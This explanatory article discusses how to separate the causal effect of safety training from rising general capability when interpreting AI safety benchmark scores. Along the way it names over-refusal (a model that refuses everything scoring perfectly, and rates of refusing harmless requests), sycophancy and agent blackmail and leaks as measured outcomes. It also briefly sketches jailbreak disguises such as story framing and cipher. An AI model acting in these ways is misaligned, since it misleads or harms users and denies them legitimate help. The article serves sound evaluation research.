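# Measuring the effect of safety training on benchmark scores while general capabilities are rising

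## Safety training, benchmark scores and causal effects

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which evaluators score how safely an AI model behaves. Developers publish these scores with their new models, and a new model often scores better than the one it replaces. Developers also train their models to behave safely, but the two models' published scores do not show whether that training caused the improvement, or how much of it.

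In a hypothetical case, developer A releases a language model that scores 60% on a safety benchmark. For the next generation, A adds safety training, meaning any training step intended to make a model behave more safely, such as practice at refusing dangerous requests or giving honest answers. The new model scores 78%. The safety training may have caused all of the 18-point increase, or none of it if the new model is simply better at everything and would have reached 78% anyway. The training's effect could even be larger than 18 points, if some other change in the new generation lowered the score and the training offset that loss.

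Companies releasing real models also report gains in capability and alignment together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as both the most intelligent and the best aligned in the world ("aligned" meaning, roughly, that it does what people intend), and credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment combined. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic says that its Fable 5.2 did as well as or better than its recent models on most alignment measures. Fable 5.2 also scored 69.9% on a coding benchmark, compared with 56.3% for its predecessor. These are the companies' own accounts, and even if they are accurate, they don't show how much of the better behaviour came from safety work.

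### How a model gets a safety score

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. To make the model usable, the developer then trains it on examples of good answers, on people's judgements of which answer is better, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. This later training includes safety training as well as training in coding, mathematics and following instructions, often in the same runs.

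The training stages after pretraining can take relatively little computation. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, DeepSeek counted 2.664 million hours of chip time for pretraining and 0.1 million for everything after it, or under 4% of the total. These figures appear in the data notes to *AI capabilities progress has sped up* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The share has grown since. Epoch AI estimates that the later stages took about 18% of all the computation for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model with far more reinforcement learning.

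Evaluators then give the finished model each item on the benchmark, such as a request for help with a crime. A grader, which may be a person, a simple rule, or another language model following written instructions, marks each response safe or unsafe. The score is the share of responses marked safe, so A's older model responded safely to 60 items in every 100. Some benchmarks count failures instead, and researchers have to invert those scores before making comparisons. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this with tests of resistance to attack, replacing the share of attacks that succeeded with the share that failed. An attack success rate of 40% becomes a safety score of 60%.

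A safety benchmark score doesn't show why a response was safe. When a request for a poison recipe is wrapped in a story about a chemistry teacher, a weak model misses the point and answers. A more capable model recognizes the request and refuses, though its developer may not have changed the refusal training. Similarly, when the safe response is to correct a popular myth, a model that knows more will correct more myths. Greater capability can also lower the score, since a model too weak to decode a request written in cipher will produce harmless nonsense, while its stronger successor may decode the request and comply. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so it matters a good deal how fast general capability has been rising.

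### General capability rises at the same time

No single benchmark can track the rise in general capabilities for long because, according to Epoch AI, models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years. The usual solution is a capability index, which summarises each model's results on many general benchmarks as one number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes one such index, which used nearly 40 benchmarks at launch.

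The statistics resemble those behind school examinations in which pupils sit different papers. Each benchmark gets an S-shaped curve that links a model's capability to its expected score. In symbols, a curve of this kind is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and s the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score one half. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together: a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can rank two models that never took the same test.

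The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally large anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long the tasks take humans. The index is refitted with each new batch of results, which shifts old scores slightly. For example, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in one edition and 126.2 in a later one.

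The table takes its values from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Each model in it set a record on release.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed point |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed point |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
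| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The highest score on the index has risen since. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Hong also found that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on real work tasks, which is a good reason not to read too much into a high value.

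Growth has also sped up. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that had set a record, and fitted a line with one bend in it, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with the record rising by about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. The 90% intervals are wide. The later rate could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the bend could fall anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI also did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve. The evidence that growth became faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed in a particular month.

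A later analysis groups models by type instead of searching for a date. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's figures. Among models without such reasoning, it rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The faster pace continued into mid-2026.

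The acceleration in capability can lead analysts to overestimate the effect of safety training. Suppose an analyst takes the rate at which safety scores rose with capability before 2024, extends it by two years, and attributes any score above that line to safety training. Over two years, capability rises about 14 index points more at the new rate than at the old one. If the benchmark follows capability, the analyst would wrongly credit safety training with the score gains from those extra points.

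Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable on the index than they are. A single index score also hides differences between skills. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A safety benchmark may depend on one skill, such as seeing through a disguised request, that has grown faster or slower than the overall score.

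Training after pretraining also raises capability. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on the index and DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7, and Epoch AI's intervals for the two do not overlap. The two models share a base model, so the training that followed pretraining must account for the 6.6-point difference. Developers do their safety training in this same phase.

### The score with the training and the score without it

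Statisticians have a standard way of saying what "caused" means in a case like A's, the potential outcomes framework. Every unit of study has two possible results, one with the treatment and one without, and the effect of the treatment is the difference between them. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, carry this over to the training of large models. Their starting point is the training recipe: everything the developer controls in a training run, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds. Write ψ for a recipe, a for a change to it, y(a) for the outcome with the change, and y(∅) for the outcome without it. The treatment effect is then

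τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The E stands for an average, which is needed because some variation in training is uncontrolled. Running the same recipe twice can give slightly different models with slightly different scores.

For developer A, ψ is the recipe of the new model without the safety training, a is the safety training, and y is the score on the benchmark. A trained the new model with the safety training, and it scored 78%. Nobody knows what it would have scored without the safety training, because A never made that model. If it would have scored 60%, the effect is 18 points. If it would have scored 70%, the effect is 8 points, and if 80%, the training lowered the score by 2 points. The observed 78% is equally compatible with all three effects.

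The older model's 60% is not the missing score, because that model had a different recipe and came from an earlier month. Subtracting 60% from 78% assumes that the new model, without safety training, would have behaved exactly like the old one, even though the best models were gaining about 14 index points a year at the time.

Because safety training comes late, A could make the missing model by going back to the base model and repeating only the later stages. König and colleagues point out that the ideal experiment costs too much at the largest scale, and that every practical study has to approximate it and rely on added assumptions, but A is better placed than this suggests because it would not have to repeat the earlier training. Outsiders usually cannot do this. Developers of closed models often keep even the models' size secret, and those who release a model's weights commonly don't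 disclose what data went into it.

### Confounders, mediators and comparison groups

Using a stand-in for the missing score goes wrong mostly because of confounders. A confounder influences both which models get the training and how they score, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of the training. The leading example in König and colleagues is calendar time. Newer families of models need much less computation to reach a given benchmark result. Better architectures could explain this, but so could changes in training data, because over the same years developers increasingly used material that resembles the benchmark tasks. Since architecture and data changed over the same period, the scores alone are not enough to separate their effects.

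Calendar time also confounds the comparison between developer A's two generations, because the later generation got both the safety training and better pretraining. A plain before-and-after comparison can mislead because the difference in scores includes the effects of everything else that A changed between the two generations.

Another option is to use a comparison group, a set of models that did not get the safety training under study. Developer B's models can serve as one, because B released models over the same period without adding that training. Comparing A's new model directly with B's new model removes the difference in dates but introduces other differences. Money may be the confounder here, since a rich developer can afford both a larger pretraining run and a larger safety team. The gaps between developers at a single date are sizable. Since January 2026, the best models with openly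 released weights have trailed the best closed ones by 8 ECI points on average, according to Epoch AI, about half a year's progress or more at the recent rate. A direct comparison between developers can mislead because their models may already have differed in capability, data and earlier training before A added the safety training.

A mediator is a variable that the training changes and that in turn changes the score. It looks much like a confounder in the data but, unlike a confounder, should not be controlled for when measuring the training's full effect. Suppose A's safety training includes practice at thinking a request through before answering. The new model reasons for longer, which helps it recognize more disguised requests and raises its score. The length of the reasoning is a mediator, so the points gained through it are part of the training's effect. An analyst who compares only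 models that reason equally long will exclude those points and underestimate the effect.

General capability can be both a confounder and a result of safety training. The growth that came from A's better pretraining is a confounder and has to be removed from the estimate. But the habit of thinking requests through may also help the new model with mathematics, in which case safety training caused some of the rise in its capability index. The index doesn't separate the two sources of growth, so subtracting all of it would also remove part of the effect of safety training, while subtracting none would leave in the effect of better pretraining.

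Developer B's models also became more capable over a period of months, but without A's safety training, so the change in B's score between its own two generations gives some idea of how A's score would have changed without that training. This holds only if A's score would then have moved as B's did. König and colleagues argue that, in studies of existing models generally, researchers cannot test from the observed data alone whether the treated and untreated models are alike in the ways that matter. They need either an experiment or prior knowledge of how the models came about.

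## Defining the effect to be measured

Developer A wants to know how many of its 18 points came from safety training. To find out, A needs a score for "the new model without its safety training", but that phrase could mean several different models, so A has to choose one first.

König and colleagues call the difference E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ] a recipe-specific treatment effect and write it as τ(a, y; ψ). The analyst has to specify in advance the treatment a, the outcome y, and the recipe ψ that the treatment modifies. The analyst also has to define ∅ by deciding what training, if any, the model would have received instead. Two analysts who make these choices differently can both correctly report different effects for the same released model.

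### Treatment, alternative, recipe and score

"Safety training" usually combines several interventions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a developer's account of a model's testing and safeguards, mentions alignment improvements at several stages, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. It also describes new training against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals) and rules for users under 18 that OpenAI worked into the later training. An analyst can study all of these interventions together or only one, but the choice greatly affects how much retraining the comparison requires. Removing changes to the pretraining data requires a new pretraining run, whereas to remove only refusal practice, the developer can go back to the base model and repeat the later training without it.

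An analyst also has to decide whether a late repair to a model is part of the treatment, because the scores before and after the repair are results of different treatments. For example, OpenAI released two newer models in November 2026, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as saying that it adjusted their refusal boundaries after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse. König and colleagues state the underlying assumption, consistency, as the requirement that a treated model's observed score equals the score defined for that treatment. If one developer's "safety training" is refusal practice and another's is data filtering, a study that pools their models under one label has no single treatment for the assumption to apply to.

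The definition must also specify the alternative to safety training. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) write an effect as E[Y(a) − Y(a′)], the average difference between two options. This notation is useful because the analyst has to name the second option, a′. It could be no further training, so that A skips the safety steps, or equal training without safety content, so that A fills the same number of steps with ordinary requests about recipes, spreadsheets and code.

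If the comparison model skips the safety training steps, the measured effect includes anything that extra training of any sort would have done, such as teaching the model to follow instructions more closely. Training the comparison model on ordinary requests for the same number of steps removes this general effect, but the choice of requests also matters. Extra coding practice, for example, might make the model more capable and so better at spotting disguised requests, or it might weaken some refusals the model had already learned. The analyst should therefore report which requests were used. A developer deciding whether to run the additional steps at all needs the comparison with no additional training, while one who wants to know whether the safety content caused the effect needs the comparison with equal training.

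In practice, many developers are replacing an old safety programme with a new one, so the alternative to the new programme is last year's safety training. The new programme's effect may be far smaller when compared with the old programme than when compared with no safety training.

The effect depends on the training recipe, including the order of the steps. Refusal practice at the very end of training may have a stronger effect than the same practice followed by months of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. For A, the relevant recipe is the new model's, since A is meant to explain that model's 78%.

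The choice of score can decide whether a new model looks safer or less safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares it with the less capable Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to single requests, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. An analyst who chose the benchmark after seeing these results could report either a gain or a loss, which is a good reason to choose it beforehand.

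A single score is often not enough to measure the effect of safety training, because a model that refuses everything will get a perfect score on a benchmark of harmful requests. OpenAI's card for Astra also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests, and an analyst can treat that rate as a second outcome and measure the effect of safety training on it separately.

The definition must also specify whether the score measures the model alone or the model plus the safeguards around it. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the filters it uses in production. It ran the tests for under-18s with its protections for that age group in place, which it describes as partly trained behaviour and partly safeguards outside the model. A gain on the tests for under-18s could therefore come from a better outside safeguard, with no change in training.

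A's question might then be how much the new model's share of safe responses, measured without outside filters, changes when its recipe includes refusal and honesty practice after pretraining instead of an equal amount of practice on ordinary requests.

### The same training on a weak and a strong model

The same safety training can have different effects on models of different capability. In a hypothetical example, two base models of different capability go through the same safety training. Their scores without safety training come from versions that had all the other later training.

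| Base model | Score without safety training | Score with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 55% | 63% | 8 points |
| Strong | 70% | 74% | 4 points |

The strong model gains less because it already recognises many of the requests that the training teaches the weak model to recognise. It also gains less partly because it has fewer failures to correct, but the training removes a smaller share of those failures too. Per 100 items, it removes 4 of the strong model's 30 failures (about 13%) and 8 of the weak model's 45 (about 18%).

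Suppose the developer moves from the weak model without safety training to the strong model with it, and the score rises 19 points, from 55% to 74%. The number of points credited to training depends on which change is counted first, and either order gives a correct split. If training is counted first, the score goes from 55% to 63% and then to 74%, which gives 8 points to training and 11 to capability. If capability is counted first, the score goes from 55% to 70% and then to 74%, which gives 15 points to capability and 4 to training. Added separately to the weak model, the two changes are worth 8 and 15 points, or 23 in total. Together they add only 19 because they partly correct the same failures.

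Averaging the two orders gives training 6 points. That is a reasonable way to divide credit, but neither model gains 6 points from the training. Naming the recipe removes the ambiguity. The developer released the strong model, so the effect of safety training on the released model is 4 points, and the 8 points are the effect on the model it replaced.

Safety training can have a larger effect on more capable models. On a benchmark of requests written in cipher, for example, it will not improve the score of a model too weak to read them, but it may greatly improve the score of a stronger one. Measuring how the effect changes with capability requires scores for the weaker and stronger models, each with and without safety training. Experiments that vary both model size and safety training can provide these scores.

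### Total effect and effect at fixed capability

In the table, the base models already differed in capability before safety training. But safety training can also raise or lower capability. For example, heavy refusal training can make a model worse at legitimate chemistry. The *total effect* of safety training on the score includes any effect it has through changing capability, while the *effect at fixed capability* excludes it.

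Write C(a) for the model's capability with the training, C(∅) for its capability without it, and y(a, c) for the average score of a trained model whose capability is c. Then

total effect = y(a, C(a)) − y(∅, C(∅))

effect at fixed capability = y(a, c) − y(∅, c)

The strong model's total effect is 4 points. Suppose the training lowered its capability index by 2 points, and the capability slope at that level is 1, meaning that each index point is worth one point on the safety benchmark. The loss of capability cost the model 2 points, so at fixed capability the training added 6. If the training had instead raised the index by 2 points, 2 of the 4 points would have come through capability and only 2 would remain at fixed capability. When the slope is roughly constant over the range,

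total effect ≈ effect at fixed capability + capability slope × change in capability caused by the training

König and colleagues' definition gives the total effect, since y(a) is the trained model's score, regardless of how the training changed it. A developer choosing between two recipes should usually want the total effect, because users get the whole model, including any capability the training added or removed. The effect at fixed capability suits a critic who suspects that a "safety programme" is mostly general training under another name. It may be close to zero for training that works mainly by making a model better at understanding requests, even if the total effect is large.

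The effect at fixed capability is also harder to define. To restore the 2 index points that training took away, someone would have to raise the model's capability by other means, perhaps with more pretraining or extra practice in mathematics. Those two methods could produce the same index value but different safety scores, so the definition is incomplete until the analyst specifies which one applies. The total effect doesn't have this problem because the developer could in principle build both of the models it compares. Estimating the effect at fixed capability by adjusting for capability measured after training can also introduce bias.

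### Four kinds of validity

Once the effect is defined, the analyst can ask whether the available data determine it. Frauen and colleagues call this identifiability, and it depends on assumptions as well as data. König and colleagues borrow a social-science scheme that sorts the ways an estimate can differ from the defined effect into four kinds.

*Statistical validity* concerns whether a difference in scores could be due to chance. If A trains only one model with the safety training and one without, part of the gap between their scores may come from the random seeds. In a review of 445 benchmark articles, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

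Even a large, repeatable difference can have a cause other than safety training, which is a problem of *internal validity*. In A's case, the obvious alternative is better pretraining in the later generation, and another is selection. König and colleagues cite evidence that some laboratories privately test many variants of a model and publish the best score. If A tested ten safety-trained variants and released the highest scorer, its 78% would include some luck. Comparing it with an older model that A had tested only once would attribute that luck to the training.

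*External validity* is whether a real effect carries over to the recipe in question. A flawless experiment on the weak model could yield 8 points, which would still be the wrong number for the strong one. König and colleagues describe a mixed record for experiments on small models. One team accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Other predictions failed when the training data or settings changed, and conclusions about which data to use could reverse. More small runs cannot settle whether a result holds at full size, so researchers have to check it on larger models.

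Averaging over many model families creates a similar problem. Like the 6 points above, the average may not describe any particular model, even if it is very precise.

*Construct validity* concerns whether the treatment and outcome studied are the ones named in the question. Suppose A's real treatment mixes safety examples into months of later training, and a researcher imitates it by giving a finished model a short extra round of safety examples. This tests the right model with a different treatment. König and colleagues point to a precedent in privacy research. Researchers studying how much pretraining data a model leaks often train a finished model on the data several times, although a model may see each example only once in pretraining. Repetition increases memorization, so these studies tend to overestimate leakage. Similarly, concentrating the safety examples at the end of training could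 make safety training look more effective than it is.

The measured outcome can also differ from the one the question is about. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a language model judge that favours long responses. If safety training makes answers longer, the judge will give them higher scores for their length, and grading more answers will make the estimate more precise without removing this bias. König and colleagues leave aside whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests, since that doubt would remain even after an ideal experiment.

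### A system card's comparison of two models

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. It gives the share of attacks each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Astra's refusal rates were high, and its predecessors' were lower. OpenAI believes that Astra's result reflects the effectiveness of its robustness training.

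That may well be right, but a good deal else changed between Sol and Astra.

| What changed | Bearing on the refusal rate |
|---|---|
| General capability, from 162 to 166 on Epoch AI's index | Could raise it with no new safety training, if Astra sees through more disguises |
| Composition of the pretraining data | Part of the treatment only if the definition reaches back to pretraining |
| Grading during reinforcement learning | May affect both safety and capability |
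| Training against jailbreaks | The treatment that OpenAI credits |
| Rules for under-18s and stricter refusals for users flagged as high-risk | Safety training with other aims, which may spill over into refusals generally |
| Monitoring of the model's tool use | None, because OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards |

Even the name "Sol" is ambiguous without a date, because OpenAI released a new version in August 2026 while some products still used the July version. The Astra card also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those tested at launch.

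The comparison does measure the causal effect of switching models well. Frauen and colleagues discuss systems that send each user's query to one of several models. If such a system sends the hardest queries to the largest model, its records can make that model look worse than it is. OpenAI avoided this by giving every model the same prompts. A customer who expects attacks like these and wants to know what would happen if they replaced Sol with Astra can learn a lot from the table. The customer shouldn't expect the same gap in ordinary use, because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, and OpenAI says the older models' results don't represent normal traffic. Ulurmak and Kurban caution more generally that a system card can be authoritative about the developer's own procedure without being independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

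Measuring the effect of the robustness training requires comparing Astra with a model built by the same recipe without that training, and the table doesn't include one. As a useful precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data, so on that half Astra could not succeed just by having learned the habits of the attackers it trained against. But a more capable model would also cope better with unfamiliar attacks, so success on that half could come from either the robustness training or greater general capability.

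Anthropic has a model closer to the missing model. To measure how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, it tested a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Running that variant and the released model on the same safety benchmark would remove most of the differences between Astra and Sol. Anthropic would still have to say how much safety training the variant kept and what training, if any, replaced the rest.

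## Testing how closely a safety score follows general capability

Hardly anyone outside developer A can build its new model without the safety training, but anyone with benchmark results for a few dozen models can check whether the more capable ones tend to get higher safety scores. If they do, a gain like A's could easily have come from greater general capability. Ren and colleagues published a large check of this kind in July 2024 because they were worried about *safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

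### From many benchmarks to one correlation

The calculation starts with each model's scores on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Ren and colleagues standardised the scores on each benchmark by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. On every benchmark, a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average, so a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the rest.

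They then reduced the 12 values for each model to one with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. Models that do well on one general benchmark usually do well on the others, so this sum works as a capability index:

capability index of model i = w₁B_i1 + w₂B_i2 + … + w₁₂B_i12

Here B_ij is the standardised score of model i on benchmark j, and w_j is the weight of that benchmark. Among chat models, this single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 1.10, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

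The last step compares the index with a safety benchmark, inverted where necessary so that higher means safer. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the sizes of the scores and looks only at the order of the models. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on safety. Suppose five models have the same order on both measures, except that the top two swap places. Two of the differences are then 1 and the rest 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. Identical orders give 100% and exactly reversed orders give −100%.

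Ren and colleagues ran the analysis separately on 26 chat models and 27 base models. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Questions about social groups that the passage answers | 76.8% |
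| BBQ, ambiguous | Similar questions that the passage does not answer | −37.3% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks that another model writes and refines | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. ETHICS and TruthfulQA follow general capability about as closely as an ordinary capability test does; the general benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy.

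A benchmark's subject matter poorly predicts how its scores correlate with general capability. The two halves of BBQ, a test of social bias, correlate with capability in opposite directions. The disambiguated half mostly tests reading comprehension, and its creators included it for comparison with the ambiguous half, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported it as a safety metric. Ren and colleagues also tentatively distinguish ETHICS, which tests what a model knows about morality, from MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure how it behaves. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark measure and report its correlation with capability.

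With only 26 models, these correlations are also imprecise. Using a standard approximation, the 95% interval is roughly 64% to 92% for ETHICS and −66% to +2% for ambiguous BBQ. These intervals may understate the uncertainty because they treat the models as independent, though many come from the same few families.

### The Brier score within one model and across models

Sometimes a metric measures safety well in one comparison and mostly capability in another. Ren and colleagues show this with calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be correct. Lower is better. If only the model's chosen answer counts, the score splits into two parts:

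Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the stated confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. The first part is the calibration error. The second shrinks as a model's answers become reliably correct, whether or not its confidence is well calibrated.

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model is right 90% of the time but always states 80% confidence. It is less well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10, where lower is better. Someone who used Brier scores to compare their calibration would pick the wrong model.

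Now suppose a researcher retrains the second model to state 90% without changing any of its answers. The score falls from 0.10 to 0.09, entirely because calibration improved. So the Brier score can isolate calibration within a single model whose accuracy stays the same. Across chat models, however, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The correlation was only 20.1% for the root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the first part alone.

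By the same reasoning, a safety benchmark that follows capability closely may be a poor way to compare A's two generations but a good way to compare two versions of one model that differ only in safety training.

### Results on newer models

The models in the 2024 study are more than two years old, and later work has only partly reproduced its results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 capability and safety benchmarks on 53 models, about half of them released after October 2024. They compared the model rankings on each pair of benchmarks instead of building a capability index. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The study's main findings also held for the older and newer models separately.

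Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, one of these benchmarks, correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. In a typical item, the model reads that a man and a woman go to the gym and must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

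The relation between safety scores and general capability is less stable for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared safety results for models released in 2024 and 2025 with a capability measure built from two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They later added more models.

| Outcome | Correlation, first 21 models | Correlation, 40 or 41 models |
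|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Refusing forbidden requests under jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |

Both correlations moved by over 0.2 when the sample grew, although the uncertainty is large enough that the changes could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues saw a larger change with R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of agents at work are unsafe. The share of harmless records correctly judged harmless correlated with MMLU at 0.85 among their first nine models but at 0.16 among 20, so a correlation from nine models is clearly weak evidence.

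The correlation also depends on the scoring rule. When Wang and colleagues scored the same R-Judge answers by average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71 rather than 0.16. A model can get 0.690 on the benchmark's official score by calling every record unsafe. That would beat five of the 21 models tested, even though those five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

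The choice of capability measure can also affect the result. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents tend towards dangerous behaviour, measured general capability by ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with those ratings. Ren and colleagues had classed an earlier version of the same leaderboard as an alignment benchmark, and found that its scores had a 62.1% correlation with capability.

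The newer results support the 2024 warning that some safety benchmarks mostly track capability. They don't show that a particular correlation, such as 81.2% for TruthfulQA, still holds for 2026 models, so an analyst needs to recalculate it with current models and the exact scoring rule in use.

### Correlation is not the capability slope

To estimate how many points to expect from a more capable model, developer A needs the capability slope, measured with safety training held fixed. Even an accurate correlation doesn't provide that estimate. The invented scores below show how different the slope and the correlation can be.

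| Capability index | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q | Benchmark R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 135 | 61% | 50% | 80% |
| 140 | 62% | 60% | 40% |
| 145 | 63% | 70% | 90% |
| 150 | 64% | 80% | 70% |
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Slope of best-fitting line | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

P and Q correlate perfectly with capability, but a gain of 10 index points adds 2 points on P and 20 on Q. With that capability gain, a 15-point rise on P would need some explanation besides capability, while a 15-point rise on Q would be less than capability alone predicts. R correlates weakly with capability because its scores are erratic, but its slope is five times as steep as P's.

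For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation r, which uses the scores themselves instead of ranks, the two quantities are linked:

slope = r × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capability)

The slope cannot be calculated from a rank correlation, which discards the standard deviations. Ren and colleagues therefore also considered slopes, and they regard a benchmark as prone to safetywashing when both its correlation and its slope are high. The slope also determines the size of the error when comparing developers whose models' capabilities grow at different rates.

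The slopes in the table still do not isolate the effect of capability, because the comparison does not hold safety training fixed across the models. If the most capable models also receive the most safety training, safety scores will rise with capability even where capability has no effect. If they receive the least, the difference in training can hide a real effect of capability.

Wang and colleagues looked for such differences between developers. Within individual developers, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, averaging −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for jailbreaks. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaks and over half in jailbreaks. Safety training is an obvious possible cause, but the data don't separate it from other differences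 between companies. Looking within one developer doesn't fully solve the problem either, since a developer may change its safety training with every release.

Base models offer a partial check because they haven't yet had most of their safety training. Among base models, Ren and colleagues found that general capability had a correlation of 69.7% with TruthfulQA scores and −65.6% with sycophancy scores. Differences in later safety training therefore can't fully explain those correlations. Differences in pretraining data could still contribute, including any material that resembles the benchmark questions.

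A high correlation also does not prove that safety training has no effect. Suppose new safety training adds 10 points to the Q score of each of the five models in the table. Their order stays the same, so the rank correlation is 1.0 both before and after, even though the training has a large effect. A correlation measures how models differ from one another, so it does not detect a change that raises all their scores equally. A high correlation is therefore a reason to require a better comparison before attributing 18 points to A's training, but it does not show that the training had no effect.

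### Item response theory and the case against a single safety score

All of the correlations above start from a benchmark's total score, which counts every item equally. Item response theory, the kind of exam statistics that Epoch AI's index resembles, models each item separately, with one S-shaped curve for every question instead of one for every benchmark. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model responds safely to an item is

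P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's position on the underlying trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the steepness. Statisticians call θ the model's ability and a the item's discrimination.

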